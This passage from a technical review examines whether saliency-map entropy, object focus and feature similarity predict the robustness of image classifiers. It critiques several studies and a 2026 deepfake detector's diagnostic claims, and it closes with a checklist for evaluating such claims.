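| CIFAR-10-C | 94.2 | 82.0 | 42.5 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 73.2 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 48.7 |

On ImageNet-C, AR2 reached 54.0, compared with 64.1 for AugMix. Clean error on ImageNet was 23.8% to 24.5%, close to the original network's 23.9%.

The comparison with AugMix is unfair because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions, using the benchmark's own corruption functions at severity 3, while AugMix used a single network that was not trained on those corruptions. A better sign of general benefit is that, on CIFAR-10, the repaired networks had a higher error than the original network in only 7 of 210 cases when tested on the other 14 corruptions. On ImageNet, the error was higher in about a third of the cases, by 0.84% on average. But these tests compare the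 repaired networks only with the original, so the benefit could come from training on any corrupted images.

The most important control, the column for ordinary training steps, is suspiciously weak. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error on impulse noise only from 126.9 to 126.7. Networks that train on a corruption normally become much better at handling it, as Mintun and colleagues found for impulse noise and Gao and colleagues for blur. On CIFAR-100, the control also raised clean error from 27.4% to 31.7%, which suggests poorly chosen settings. If the control just omits the map-matching steps, it also gets half as many updates as AR2. ImageNet has no such control.

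The loss also does more than move heat around. A ResNet's logit is the average of $M_c$ over the grid cells, plus a bias. If $D$ is the difference between the corrupted map and the reference map, and the bias hasn't changed, then

$$\text{MSE} = (\Delta z_c)^2 + \text{Var}(D)$$

where $\Delta z_c$ is the difference between the two logits and the variance is taken over the cells. Suppose the clean map is (4, 0, 0, 0), so that its logit is 1 without the bias. If noise weakens it to (1, 0, 0, 0), the loss is 2.25, of which 0.56 comes from the logit. If noise moves the heat to (0, 4, 0, 0), the loss is 8 and the logit hasn't changed at all.

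AR2 therefore trains the network to give a corrupted image nearly the same top logits as the original network gave the clean one. That would help accuracy regardless of which regions the saliency map highlights. Training a network to match only the logits would show how much matching the highlighted regions adds, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They showed improved maps as example pictures and didn't measure whether the networks with the most stable maps gained the most accuracy.

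### Moving relevance onto the object

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, started from pretrained vision transformers that often highlighted the background. They fine-tuned each one on only 1,500 ImageNet images, three from each of 500 classes, with an outline of the object in each image. With $R$ as the saliency map, $S$ as the object's mask and $\bar S$ as the background's mask, the saliency part of the loss is

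$$2\,\text{MSE}(R \odot \bar S,\ 0) + 0.3\,\text{MSE}(R \odot S,\ 1)$$

The first term pushes background saliency to zero, and the second pushes saliency on the object towards the maximum. Another term rewards confidence in the class the network already predicts.

Without this further term, the maps came to resemble the outlines, but accuracy fell sharply. Average object focus over the test images would have improved even though the classifier got worse.

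Training with all the terms improved accuracy on photos from new sources. The average gain over seven transformers was 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photos, and 5.0 points on ObjectNet, whose photos vary in background and viewpoint. The gain was only 0.9 points on sketches, which often have no background to ignore. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set fell by 0.8 points. Outlines from an unsupervised method worked about as well as hand-drawn ones.

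The gains depended on how the training target was defined. Chefer and colleagues' method raised the base-size ViT's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.0% to 24.1%, while two older methods that penalise gradients on the background raised it to only 17.5% and 18.9%. They found the older methods hard to tune for transformers, which may explain part of the gap. These datasets test only changes in image source, so the results support object focus as a training target for those changes but not for noise or blur.

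### Better maps without better generalisation

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began by assuming that a network with good saliency maps generalises well. They trained ResNet-18 networks with several methods that discourage them from using the area outside an expert's mask, and measured both the saliency maps and the accuracy.

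GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalise gradients outside the mask. ActDiff penalises the distance between the features of the full image and those of a masked copy, in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. An adversarial method also tries to make these two sets of features similar, but it does so by training a second network to tell them apart and the classifier to prevent this. The control is a network simply trained on the masked copies.

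The researchers built three tasks in which a misleading cue changes between training and testing.

- In the synthetic task, the network must tell one cross from two. A small box in a corner gives away the answer in training, and its position swaps at test time.
- In the first X-ray task, the network must detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients come from one of two hospital datasets, and this reverses at test time. The mask is a circle that hides the edges of the image.
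- In the second X-ray task, the network must detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in training were X-rayed from one direction. This also reverses at test time. The masks are boxes around the signs of disease.

They scored each map by selecting its most salient pixels, as many as the mask contains, and dividing the area these pixels share with the mask by the combined area of the two. On the synthetic task, networks with higher overlap generalised better, but the network trained on masked copies also generalised, even though its maps still highlighted the box.

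The link was weak on the X-rays. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the overlap for Integrated Gradients maps, each averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
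| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC most, with the adversarial method close behind, but it had the worst overlap. On the heart task, training on masked copies had the best AUC but a much lower overlap than ActDiff. Viviano and colleagues also computed overlap from plain gradients and by covering parts of the image, and reached the same conclusion.

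They also repeated both X-ray tasks without the misleading correlation. GradMask raised the overlap on the heart task from 0.42 to 0.48, but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, so training the features to ignore everything outside the boxes probably removed useful evidence.

The study's averages don't rule out a link between overlap and AUC. Across the six kinds of training, their correlation is 0.49 on the heart task and −0.12 on pneumonia, but with only six points, the 95% confidence interval for the heart task runs from −0.53 to 0.93. The samples were also small and the shifts extreme. The study is convincing evidence that overlap doesn't reliably predict which network will generalise, but weaker evidence that overlap and generalisation are unrelated.

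One reason for the mismatch is that a misleading cue can be spread across the whole image. A hospital's equipment may change the contrast of the entire X-ray, so a network that uses only the lung pixels can still learn which hospital the image came from. Masking cannot remove this cue, and a saliency map concentrated on the lungs would look reassuring even if the network relied on the contrast.

### When spreading the evidence helps

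Chefer and colleagues included a second term in their loss that spreads saliency across the object. They added it because the transformers sometimes relied on a few scattered pixels of the object, even when classifying with more than 90% confidence.

Training a classifier to spread saliency over the object conflicts with the rule that low entropy is good. A transformer with 14 by 14 patches has 196 cells. If the object fills 49 of them and the saliency is even over the object, which is the ideal map for this loss, the entropy ratio is 0.74. If four cells have all the saliency, the ratio is 0.26, so that map is better under the rule. Chefer and colleagues gave the spreading term a much smaller weight than the background term, so most of their gains may come from the background term. Still, the combined training improved robustness while aiming for maps that would often be worse under the entropy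 rule.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses saliency to make classifiers rely on more evidence. For example, a classifier should recognise a swan by its head, neck or wings, but it may rely only on the head, so its prediction changes when the head is hidden.

1. For each training image, pick a rival class from those with the highest logits, such as "coot" for a photo of a goose.
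2. Search greedily for the regions whose removal most increases the rival's score relative to the true class.
3. Keep only masks that shrink the margin between the two classes while preserving what the image shows.
4. Fill the regions with a blurred, low-frequency or average version of the image, and train on the result with the original label.

The reported gains for a CLIP transformer were 5.70% on ImageNet, about 4% under Gaussian noise, and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of objects. The method does not optimise a saliency map directly, but the results show that finding and hiding the evidence a classifier depends on can improve robustness.

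Using several cues should make a classifier more robust. Suppose blur destroys each of three cues independently with probability 0.3. A classifier that needs the head fails on 30% of the images, while one that can use any of the three cues fails on 2.7%. The classifier with the more concentrated saliency map is therefore more fragile in this example, though the difference would be smaller with real corruptions, which damage many cues at once.

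Low entropy can therefore mean that a classifier ignores a distracting background or that it depends on one fragile detail, so a fall in entropy after training is ambiguous. Object focus detects heat concentrated on the background, but it also gives a perfect score to a map with all its heat on the swan's head. Covering the hottest region and checking whether the prediction changes tests directly for dependence on one detail.

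### Consistency losses between augmented views

Ordinary augmentation trains the network to give an image and its altered version the same label, and leaves the features free to differ. A consistency loss adds a direct penalty on the difference. Al-afandi, Magyar and Horváth (2022), in *Saliency Map Based Data Augmentation*, describe the usual kind, which compares features, and propose one that compares saliency maps instead. For an augmentation $T$ and a set of layers with outputs $N_i$, the feature version is

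$$\mathcal{L}_{inv} = \sum_i \|N_i(x) - N_i(T(x))\|$$

The saliency version compares the maps $S$ after undoing the augmentation, so that a rotated object's heat lines up with the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sal} = \|S(x) - T^{-1}(S(T(x)))\|$$

The feature loss doesn't use labels, so a network that gives every image the same features would reduce it to zero. Researchers therefore add it to the ordinary classification loss. This prevents complete collapse but not milder forms of excessive invariance, and the network can still lower the feature loss by rescaling its features. Normalising each feature vector to length 1 prevents the rescaling, but the network can still add the same large constant to one feature of every image and cancel it with the last layer's bias, which inflates every cosine similarity.

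Al-afandi and colleagues argue for the saliency version because a classifier may need to detect that an object has rotated, even though it should still base its prediction on the same object. They trained ResNet-18 with nine kinds of augmentation and compared test accuracy with and without the saliency loss, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose for six of the nine and fell for three, an average gain of about 0.4 points. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the average gain was about 0.6 points.

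This is weak support. The networks reached only 72% to 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.4% for the ordinary ResNet-34 in the AR2 experiments, and a gain at the lower level may disappear in a well-trained network. The accuracies were measured on unaltered test images, so they don't show whether more consistent maps made the networks robust.

### Choosing filters by similarity

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses feature similarity to select filters instead of penalising differences. Early in training, the method repeatedly runs a batch of clean images and altered copies through the first stage of the network. It scores how similarly the filters respond to the two versions and keeps the best-scoring set so far. A second part of the score favours filters from later in training, which tend to separate classes better. The method then keeps the half of the filters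 with the most similar responses and replaces the other half with copies whose weights it shuffles and flips or transposes. These filters stay fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual.

Yang and colleagues tried several similarity measures in the same method. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, ImageNet-C, and ImageNetV2-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to a newer test set.

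| Similarity measure | ImageNet-C | ImageNetV2-C | ImageNet (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 32.9% | 24.4% | 69.2% |
| $\ell_1$ distance | 36.8% | 27.8% | 67.4% |
| $\ell_2$ distance | 36.4% | 27.6% | 67.3% |
| SVCCA | 33.2% | 24.8% | 69.6% |
| CKA | 34.8% | 26.2% | 68.6% |

SVCCA compares the main directions in which two sets of features vary. Selecting for similarity improved accuracy on corrupted images over ordinary training with every measure, but the gain ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points depending on the measure. The two simple distances reduced accuracy on clean images the most.

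The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. When Yang and colleagues repeated their method with eight random seeds, accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, a range that includes the results for CKA and both distances. Clean accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 68.5%, so the lower clean accuracy of the two distances is probably not due to the choice of seed. SVCCA's small gain is also outside the range across seeds.

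Similarity may explain only part of the gain. In a separate test, the first selection step alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the replacement step raised it to 34.8%. The replacement step uses similarity to decide which filters to keep, but it also changes half of the filters. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as flipping them.

Some of their other evidence does favour feature similarity. In ResNet-50, the method raised the CKA between clean and corrupted features at every depth and lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 72.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. They also kept either the more stable or the less stable half of a trained ResNet-18's early filters and fitted a new last layer on clean images. For all 15 corruptions, accuracy fell less between clean and corrupted images with the more stable half than with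 the less stable half.

Applying the same selection after the first stage of ResNet-18 gave 34.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the gain shrank with depth. At the deepest position, accuracy fell to 30.6%, below the 32.9% of ordinary training. Late filters respond to whole objects, so fixing them early in training and replacing half with flipped copies may cause much of this damage, whatever their similarity. But researchers who report feature similarity as a diagnostic usually measure it at the input of the last layer, close to where selecting for it made this network less robust.

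## Judging a published claim: a 2026 deepfake detector

A deepfake detector is an image classifier with two classes, real and fake. The developers of a detector that came fourth in a 2026 contest used Score-CAM entropy and feature similarity to support their claim of robustness. They also published direct scores for the same networks, so readers can check the diagnostics against those scores.

### The contest and the detector

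*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which entrants had to score 1,000 public test images, half of them fake. The organisers had degraded the images with noise, blur, compression and some less common alterations, such as laying a faint enlarged copy of the picture over itself. Every image is a face cropped with some margin, so there isn't much background. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a random fake image gets a higher "fake" score than a random real one.

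Le-Phan, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection*, present the detector. It relies on DINOv2-Giant, the largest DINOv2 model, which they adapted with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They trained on 377,343 frames from 14 datasets and applied up to 15 random degradations to each image. The detector combines three networks, which they call streams:

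- The global stream gets the central 252 by 252 pixels of the 256 by 256 image, which is nearly all of it.
- The crop stream gets a box 1.3 times the size of the face, resized to 252 by 252 pixels.
- The fusion stream gets a 224 by 224 input. It joins the class token of DINOv2 to that of a frozen CLIP model, and a three-layer network makes the prediction from both.

The baseline is the global stream trained without the degradations. The final detector rounds each stream's probability to the nearest 0.1 and averages the three, giving the crop stream half the weight of each of the others. Its AUC was 0.8775 on the public test and 0.8523 on a private test that only the organisers could run.

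### The two diagnostic claims

Le-Phan and colleagues degraded the public test images further in steps and averaged both diagnostics over all the images at each severity. Saliency entropy rose quickly for the baseline and moderately for the crop and global streams, but stayed flat and below 9.0 for the fusion stream. The researchers interpret rising entropy as "attention drift", in which the network stops responding to the face and responds to background noise instead.

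Feature similarity here is the cosine between the class tokens of the original image and its degraded copy. The baseline's cosine fell below 0.3 by severity 0.5. All three streams kept a higher cosine than the baseline, and the crop stream's was the highest under strong degradation.

The original images in this comparison (severity 0) are the test images as the organisers supplied them, which are already degraded. The cosine therefore measures how far the features move from those of a degraded image. A network could still score well if the organisers' noise had scrambled its features, as long as further noise changed them little.

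### What an entropy of 9.0 means

Le-Phan and colleagues use the usual formula for saliency entropy but don't state the base of the logarithm or the size of the map. The entropy value they report rules out some combinations of base and map size.

| Map and unit | Highest possible entropy | Effective area at 9.0 | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 by 18 patches, nats | 5.78 | Impossible | – |
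| 18 by 18 patches, bits | 8.34 | Impossible | – |
| 252 by 252 pixels, nats | 11.06 | 8,103 pixels | 12.8% |
| 224 by 224 pixels, nats | 10.82 | 8,103 pixels | 16.1% |
| 252 by 252 pixels, bits | 15.95 | 512 pixels | 0.8% |

DINOv2 uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a 252-pixel input gives an 18 by 18 grid. An entropy near 9 is too high for that grid in either bits or nats, so the maps must have been enlarged before the entropy was computed. The unit is very unlikely to be bits. After bilinear enlargement, a map with a single hot patch away from the edge has an entropy of about 9.06 bits, so an average below 9.0 would mean the typical map highlights one patch or less. In nats, 9.0 corresponds to an effective area of about 41 patches, which is plausible for part of a face.

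The fusion stream's smaller input could account for some of its advantage. If each map kept its own network's input size, the ceiling was 0.24 lower for the fusion stream than for the others. A fusion map and a global map with heat over the same share of the picture would then differ by 0.24, and the fusion map would look more concentrated. The paper doesn't state whether all the maps were resized to one grid, so a gap of about 0.24 between two curves could come entirely from the difference in input size.

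The crop stream has the opposite problem, because cropping enlarges the face. A box 1.3 times as wide and as high as the face has 1.69 times its area, so the face fills about 59% of the crop. A map spread evenly over the face alone has an entropy of about 10.5 nats there. If the face fills 30% of the global stream's input, the same map has an entropy of 9.9 nats. The crop stream would therefore rank as less focused by entropy, even though both maps cover exactly the face.

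### The diagnostics next to the scores

| Network | Saliency entropy as severity rises | Cosine as severity rises | Validation AUC (100 images) | Public test AUC (1,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Rises quickly | Falls quickly | 0.8422 | 0.8465 |
| Global stream | Rises moderately | Holds up better | 0.9303 | 0.8713 |
| Crop stream | Rises moderately | Highest | 0.8805 | 0.8705 |
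| Fusion stream | Flat, lowest | Holds up better | 0.9170 | 0.8669 |

The fusion stream has the lowest entropy but the lowest public test AUC of the three streams. The crop stream has the most stable features but the lowest validation AUC. The global stream leads on neither diagnostic but has the highest AUC on both sets.

The AUC scores are too close to rank the streams, so this doesn't show that the diagnostics rank them wrongly. With 500 real and 500 fake images, the standard error of an AUC near 0.87 is about 0.011, and the largest gap between two streams is 0.0044. On the 100 validation images, the standard error is about 0.03. The baseline scored 0.025 below the global stream on the public test, about twice the standard error of either score. All the networks scored the same images, so this difference is more certain than it would be with separate samples, and the baseline also scored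 lower on validation. The baseline is therefore probably worse, and both diagnostics are consistent with that.

That agreement is weak evidence for the diagnostics. A diagnostic that ordered four networks at random would put the worst one last a quarter of the time. Even a correlation of 0.9 across four networks has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to nearly 1.

It's also unfair to judge the diagnostics only by these AUCs, which were measured on the images as supplied, because the claims are about degraded images. Le-Phan and colleagues measured AUC at rising severities. The baseline fell below 0.60 under combined degradations, while the ensemble stayed at about 0.70, and above 0.75 under the strongest blur, noise or JPEG compression alone. But those results are for the baseline and the ensemble, while the diagnostics describe the separate streams. The fusion stream's flat entropy needs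 comparing with that stream's AUC at the same severities.

### Other explanations for the curves

The baseline and the global stream are the only pair that differ in just one way, the degradations used in training. The crop and fusion streams also differ from the baseline in their input or architecture, and either difference can change a diagnostic for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The crop stream's maps can't show that the network learned to ignore the background, because cropping removed most of it. Cropping is more useful for testing whether drift to the background hurts detection, since the detector should improve if it does. The crop stream did no better on the public test, with an AUC of 0.8705 against 0.8713 for the global stream. However, the supplied images had little background to begin with, and the comparison provides little evidence about stronger noise.

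Missing images could also raise the crop stream's averages. A standard face detector failed on 15% of the challenge data, and a series of image-restoring filters lowered the failure rate to 1.8%. The ensemble skips the crop stream when no face is found. Failures are probably more common at higher severities. If the averages leave those images out, the crop stream's curve covers only images that were still clear enough to find a face in.

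Le-Phan and colleagues gave the crop stream the smallest weight because heavy degradation often hides the fine traces of forgery it relies on. The crop stream still has the most stable features of the networks. This is possible because features can describe the same face in the same way after the evidence of forgery has gone.

Training never changed the CLIP part of the fusion stream, so some of the stream's stability may come from CLIP itself and be unrelated to detecting fakes. It is also unclear whether the fusion maps come from DINOv2's patch tokens, CLIP's or both. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of three deepfake detectors, left its CLIP-based detector out of the saliency analysis because that detector provides a single pooled vector instead of a spatial map. Patch tokens can provide a map, but not a meaningful one if they come from the last block.

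The fusion stream's three-layer head may also produce logits on a different scale from the single linear layer of the other streams. Score-CAM heatmaps are more concentrated when the logits are larger, so the different heads alone could cause a difference in entropy.

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in DINOv2-Giant, so heat on an empty patch of background could be an artefact of these tokens rather than drift.

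The direct evidence that the networks focus on the background comes from selected images. In one fake image at severity 0.4, the baseline and the global stream highlighted background noise and gave fake probabilities of 0.46 and 0.50, while the crop and fusion streams highlighted the face and gave 0.64 and 0.65. The first two count as errors at a threshold of 0.5, but AUC does not depend on a threshold, and it would not change if the real images' scores fell by as much under the same noise.

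The seventh-placed team in the contest, HIT-VIRLAB, trained its detector to produce consistent features for an original image and its degraded copy. Its AUC fell from 0.8418 on the public test to 0.7620 on the private one, the largest fall among the seven teams with private scores. This hints at how well feature stability works as a training goal, but the detector had 92 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for Le-Phan and colleagues' detector, so its size may explain the result better than its training objective does.

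### What the evidence supports

The direct results are good evidence that training on degraded images made the detector more robust. The global stream scored higher than the same network trained on undegraded images, and the ensemble lost much less AUC than the baseline as severity rose. The training degradations included noise, blur and JPEG compression, so the AUC curves show robustness to familiar alterations. The contest is a harder test because its public images also had salt-and-pepper noise and black-and-white filters, which Le-Phan and colleagues don't name among their training degradations. The private images added two more unusual degradations and another method of making fakes, and the detector kept fourth place.

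The diagnostics support only the claim that the baseline's class tokens and saliency maps changed more under added degradation than those of the networks trained on degraded images. This is expected, because training on degraded copies usually makes features less sensitive to the degradations. The results don't show that the fusion stream is more robust than the others, or that its low entropy helps it detect fakes.

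Le-Phan and colleagues could test the diagnostics properly with networks they already have. They reported public test AUCs for nine single networks, from 0.8130 for an adapted CLIP-Large to 0.8713 for the global stream. Computing entropy and cosine for all nine, along with each network's AUC at every severity, would more than double the number of networks compared. Nine is still a small sample, and a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.90. Even so, a diagnostic that failed to separate these networks would be hard to defend.

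Because there are more images than networks, Le-Phan and colleagues could check within one stream whether the images whose entropy rose most, or whose cosine fell most, were also those whose fake score moved furthest in the wrong direction. The global and crop streams have a linear last layer, so that movement can be computed exactly from the same class tokens.

A simple test of the drift is to paint everything outside the face box grey in the degraded images, which removes the background noise. If that noise was misleading the global stream, the stream's AUC at severity 0.4 should rise. If the AUC stays the same, the heat on the background was probably harmless or an artifact of Score-CAM.

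One of the nine networks is a version of the global stream that takes 224 by 224 inputs. Its maps have the same 16 by 16 patch grid as the fusion stream's, so comparing the two would test the entropy claim without a difference in map size.

### A checklist for claims like this

1. Find the direct scores first. Look for accuracy or AUC at each severity, for every network that gets a diagnostic, with a standard error.
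2. Identify the reference image. If severity 0 is already degraded, the diagnostics measure only the additional change.
3. List every difference between the networks. If they differ in input size, cropping, architecture and training at once, a difference in a diagnostic has no single explanation.
4. For saliency maps, state the method, layer, target class and software, whether the weights use logits or probabilities, and what happens to negative values and the minimum.
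5. For entropy, state the base and the grid, put all maps on the same grid, and convert the result to an effective area. Check that the number is possible on the stated grid.
6. If the claim is about where the network looks, measure object focus and report what an even map would score.
7. For cosine similarity, say which vector it compares, and report the similarity between unrelated images and between images of different classes.
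8. Count the images behind each average, including any that a face detector or other preprocessing step dropped.
9. Repeat the saliency map with randomised weights. For a vision transformer, also plot the token norms.
10. Count the networks. With fewer than about ten, treat agreement between a diagnostic and robustness as an illustration, and with more, control for accuracy on unaltered images and compare the diagnostic with prediction consistency.
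11. Check that the training did not reward the diagnostic itself.
12. Test the explanation by changing the image. Cover the region that supposedly misleads the network, or the one it supposedly relies on, and measure the score again.
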